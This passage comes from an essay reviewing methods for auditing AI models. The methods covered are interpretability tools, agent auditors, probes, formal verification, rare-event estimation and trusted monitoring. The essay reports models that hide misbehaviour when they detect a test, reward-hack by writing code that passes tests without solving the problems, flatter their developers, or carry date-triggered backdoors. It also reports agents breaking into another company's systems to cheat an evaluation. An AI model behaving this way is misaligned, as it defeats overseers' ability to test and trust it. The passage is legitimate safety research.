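| Many varied conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
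| Many varied openings that the model had to use for its reply | 51.6% |
| A change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model writes the prompts and the agent reads the responses, without examining the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models.

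Internal tools helped in some cases. When the agent could only chat, it usually missed the scepticism about regulation, finding it in 1 of 16 attempts on one model. A sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about policy, and it then succeeded 8 times. But starting the model's replies in varied ways worked 15 times. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise, and no internal tool helped the agent find this. When that model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

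The agent itself caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder showed features for the formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is also far from the strongest model available now, so these rates probably understate what an AI auditor could achieve.

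In another way, the rates overstate what a real audit could achieve, because nobody tells a real auditor which of ten guesses is correct. Suppose auditors could always recognise a correct guess, never raised a false alarm, and began with a 10% suspicion that a model had one of these behaviours. Finding nothing with a method that succeeds 58% of the time should lower their suspicion to about 4.5%. With a method that succeeds 22% of the time, it should fall only to about 8%, and few people would release a dangerous system on that basis.

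### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that narrow training often leaves something out of place inside a model. For example, researchers trained one model to keep a secret word. An auditor could look at which concepts were active as the model began its reply and pick out one that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other possible causes.

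The researchers studied natural behaviours by editing prompts. When asked to explain a short program, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. The mistake came from the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

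An automated system produced thousands of explanations like this one, each supported by experiments. Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to test sparse autoencoders and two kinds of model that describe activations in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved on its predictions from the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and when another Claude model spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

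The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. Descriptions written by one tool explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. An auditor reading these outputs would usually have to work out the link themselves.

The test is limited to behaviours whose cause can be found by editing the prompt, so nobody needs a tool to find it. The predictors also couldn't alter the model's activations, which would have come close to running the experiment. The result is strong evidence against relying on these three tools to identify causes, but much weaker evidence about methods that trace circuits through the weights.

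Developers already use such tools on models they are about to release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that written descriptions of activations helped to diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and revealed that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Training rewards the descriptions for containing enough information to reconstruct the activations, but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four of the published diagnoses. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour. That makes the tool less impressive, but a tool that picked the right guess from a long list of plausible ones would still save an auditor a lot of work.

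Audits have done better when the auditors knew exactly which property they wanted to check. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had realised it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that realisation, the model misbehaved more often. The researchers could tell that the tests had overstated how well the model behaves without understanding the rest of the model.

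Reward hacking is another property that researchers can check for. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating, and probes that detect it while a model is working. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has an interest in the result, but other researchers can test the claim.

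Probes need labelled examples, and an auditor has none for a fault that nobody has thought of. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's own neurons could be used instead. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So it is normally better to train a classifier when good labels exist, and neurons are most useful when they don't.

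The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had added to a model through further training. The method compares each neuron with the same neuron before that training. Developers can make this comparison because they keep earlier versions of the model, but the method is harder to use for a goal that emerged gradually while the model first learned from text, when almost everything was changing.

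Shone and Dunlap's most worrying finding is about "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The unlearned models did badly on questions about cyberattacks, as intended. But most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how this happened. Someone who only asked the models questions could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

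### Proofs of safety

Another plan relies on proof instead of an audit. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which outcomes are unacceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Some versions prove only that an unacceptable outcome has a low probability.

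Suppose an AI system controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model describes the ways blood sugar can respond to a dose, and the specification sets a minimum blood sugar level. The verifier has to prove that no possible series of readings would lead the system to push blood sugar below that minimum. If the world model leaves out exercise, the patient may collapse after a long run even though the proof is valid.

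Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the world accurate enough to turn them into guarantees about serious harm. For example, proving that a DNA-printing machine will never make a dangerous virus would require a formal account of which sequences are dangerous, and biologists can't reliably predict that from the sequence. Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup system when events fall outside that range. This works well for an insulin pump but helps less with a system that advises millions of people, because nobody has a formal definition of bad advice.

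Even a perfect understanding of the network would not remove the difficulty with world models. Opacity does matter for the verifier, which needs a proof short enough to find and check. If no explanation of the relevant behaviour were much shorter than a check of every input, the plan would fail for any realistic system.

Verifiers can already handle fairly large networks when the question is narrow. The field's annual competition has included an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters, with the task of proving that very small changes to a picture would not alter the network's answer. Language models are harder to verify. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, but Ladner and Althoff had to work on it one layer at a time because verifiers don't yet scale to the whole model. The largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters.

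Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting what the network can do, as with the agent that had no permission to write to the backup disk. A few lines of ordinary code could stop the pump from delivering more than five units in an hour. An AI system can also write a program or a plan together with a proof that it meets a specification. The Riemann proof suggests that writing long proofs is becoming a much smaller obstacle. But a proof can't be better than the specification, and writing the specification still depends largely on human judgement.

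### Estimating rare behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how likely a catastrophe is without proving that it can't happen. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), defines the task as estimating the probability of a specified catastrophic event, given a model and a distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small for the event to show up in random tests. Even an event with a probability of one in a trillion could matter, because it could become far more common when conditions differ from those in the tests.

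Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates in some news articles, but a capable model might notice that the name of the president looks wrong. With low-probability estimation, the tester can instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure about, so that a tiny share of the articles would convince the model. An algorithm that analysed the model's internals might find three neurons that each check a different detail, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. It could then raise the estimated probability of misbehaviour even if nobody had ever seen the three fire together. The developer could then reject the model or train it further.

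ARC tested several methods on small transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next word was a particular unlikely word, such as "tree". The researchers chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing. To learn the true probabilities, they ran the models about a billion times.

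The best method that used the model's internals ran the model on a sample of inputs, split each input's activations in the last hidden layer into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, and a sorting trick keeps the computation needed close to that of the original thousand runs. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

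The other main approach, *importance sampling*, works without an understanding of the model's structure. Suppose the model is much more likely to output "tree" after the word "forest". The algorithm draws inputs that contain "forest" 100 times as often as normal, and gives each of them a hundredth of the normal weight when it estimates the probability of "tree".

The method that used the model's internals did clearly better than ordinary sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling. It used only the last layer, so the comparison was a weak test of whether deeper understanding would help. ARC then turned to networks with random weights and has since beaten sampling on those, but not on realistic trained transformers.

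This plan can tolerate more opacity than an audit can, because an algorithm must be able to use the explanation but people needn't understand it. The plan would fail if the network had no structure for an algorithm to exploit, which is why ARC cares about the no-coincidence conjecture. It would also fail if finding the structure took too much computation, as it might with a backdoor that activates only when given a secret password.

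People would still have to define the catastrophe. An audience member objected that real disasters would involve long interactions rather than one bad input. Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to cover whole conversations and any programs the model ran, which he said sounds "scarily ambitious".

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids part of that problem because nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. It raises an alarm when a model behaves well for an unfamiliar reason. Most experiments so far have used a cruder substitute, which records the model's activations in ordinary cases and measures how far the activations in a new case lie from the usual range.

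In 2025 David Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors of this kind on "quirky" language models, which other researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. This is disappointing because the quirk's obvious trigger made it an easy case. But the full method remains largely untested, because these detectors measured only whether the activations were unusual and didn't use any explanation of why the model normally got the answer right.

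### Letting AI systems explain

If AI agents do the tracing, a network's size need not defeat any of these plans, but the developers need reasons to believe what the agents report.

The simplest idea is to ask the model about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two language models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved a lot, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. But when the researchers trained one model on data about another, it predicted the other model's behaviour as accurately as that model predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. When the models learned to explain their behaviour freely, their explanations helped weak readers predict what the model would do, but misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

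Other evidence on introspection is no more reassuring. In a common experiment, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Shiller (2026, *LLM Introspection*) repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and found the results "fairly messy". Much of what looked like introspection had other explanations. However, the models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies that don't let outsiders examine them.

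A separate agent could explain the model instead. Developers can measure how often the agent makes honest mistakes by giving it models with planted faults, as in AuditBench. Its honesty is harder to measure, because an agent with a hidden goal might report correctly on planted faults and lie about real ones. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2023 that developers use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. The weaker model is less likely to be able to deceive developers, but more likely to miss deception by the stronger one. Developers might build a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger successor. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole chain would have only about a 60% chance of success.

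If understanding a model required concepts that humans can't grasp, people would be especially dependent on the AI agents that study it. An agent might correctly conclude that the model was dangerous but be unable to explain why to anyone. The developers could still act on that conclusion, but they would be relying on the agent as they would on a thermometer, and would need similar evidence that it was reliable.

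### What two sceptics deny

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for mechanisms inside AI is misguided. They compare neural networks with the weather, brains and other complex systems, which people can't reduce to a few parts with simple relationships. If engineers could write down short rules for recognising a cat, they wouldn't have needed a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to years of interpretability research that has produced few practical results. They prefer to study large patterns of activation that correspond to properties such as honesty, without first working out what the small parts do.

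Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly claim that large networks have no compact explanation. Their argument about rules doesn't establish this, because engineers train networks when nobody knows the rules, even if short rules exist. For example, one small network learned to add by turning around a circle, a method that can be described in a few lines. Their comparison with weather is more persuasive for a network that has learned from much of the internet. But meteorologists can explain why a particular storm formed even though they can't summarise the weather, and an auditor may need only that kind of explanation. So audits of chosen properties could succeed even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about whole networks, and their own preferred approach depends on such audits succeeding.

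Nanda made a narrower objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from May 2025. He argued that nothing like current methods will let developers say with high confidence that a model isn't deceptive, because every method leaves part of the model unexplained and the deception might be in that part. It is much easier to show that a model contains a suspicious pattern than to show that it contains none. His objection is about how much effort the available tools take and how well they work, and it doesn't imply that deceptive models have no compact explanation or that people couldn't understand one.

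Nanda concluded that developers should use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because he doesn't expect tests of behaviour to be reliable either. Barez and colleagues likewise hold that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive models. Suppose an internal check and a test of behaviour would each miss one deceptive model in five. If their failures are independent, only one in 25 would get past both. But if both miss the same models, the second check adds nothing. An internal check is therefore most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the behavioural test does. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model's ability to recognise tests compromised the behavioural results but was detectable in its activations.

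How reassuring this is depends on how much harm one missed model could do. Missing one in 25 might be tolerable for a customer-service chatbot, but MIRI would say that rate is hopeless for a superintelligence. Nanda's argument doesn't show how to reach the reliability MIRI wants, though it is a reason to prefer two imperfect checks to one.

### Relying on tested performance

Instead of trying to understand a system, developers could trust it because it has performed well. Reliabilists think this kind of trust is often justified. Doctors have long trusted general anaesthetics on the same basis. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully agree on how these drugs cause unconsciousness.

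This plan doesn't require anyone to look inside the AI, so no kind of opacity would defeat it. Its weakness is that it can miss rare failures. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained the problem in 1993 for software that controls aircraft, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a program meets this target, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure.

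AI developers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. With a million copies, three billion hours of testing takes about four months. The evidence would be excellent if the tests were a fair sample of what the system will face in use. The tests won't be a fair sample if the system can recognise them, or if it will have powers in use that are too dangerous to give it in a trial, such as a real ability to seize control of a power grid.

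Anaesthetics also fail one patient at a time, so doctors can notice a problem and change the dose or the drug. But copies of a model share the same weights, so a condition that makes one fail, such as the arrival of a particular year, could make them all fail on the same day.
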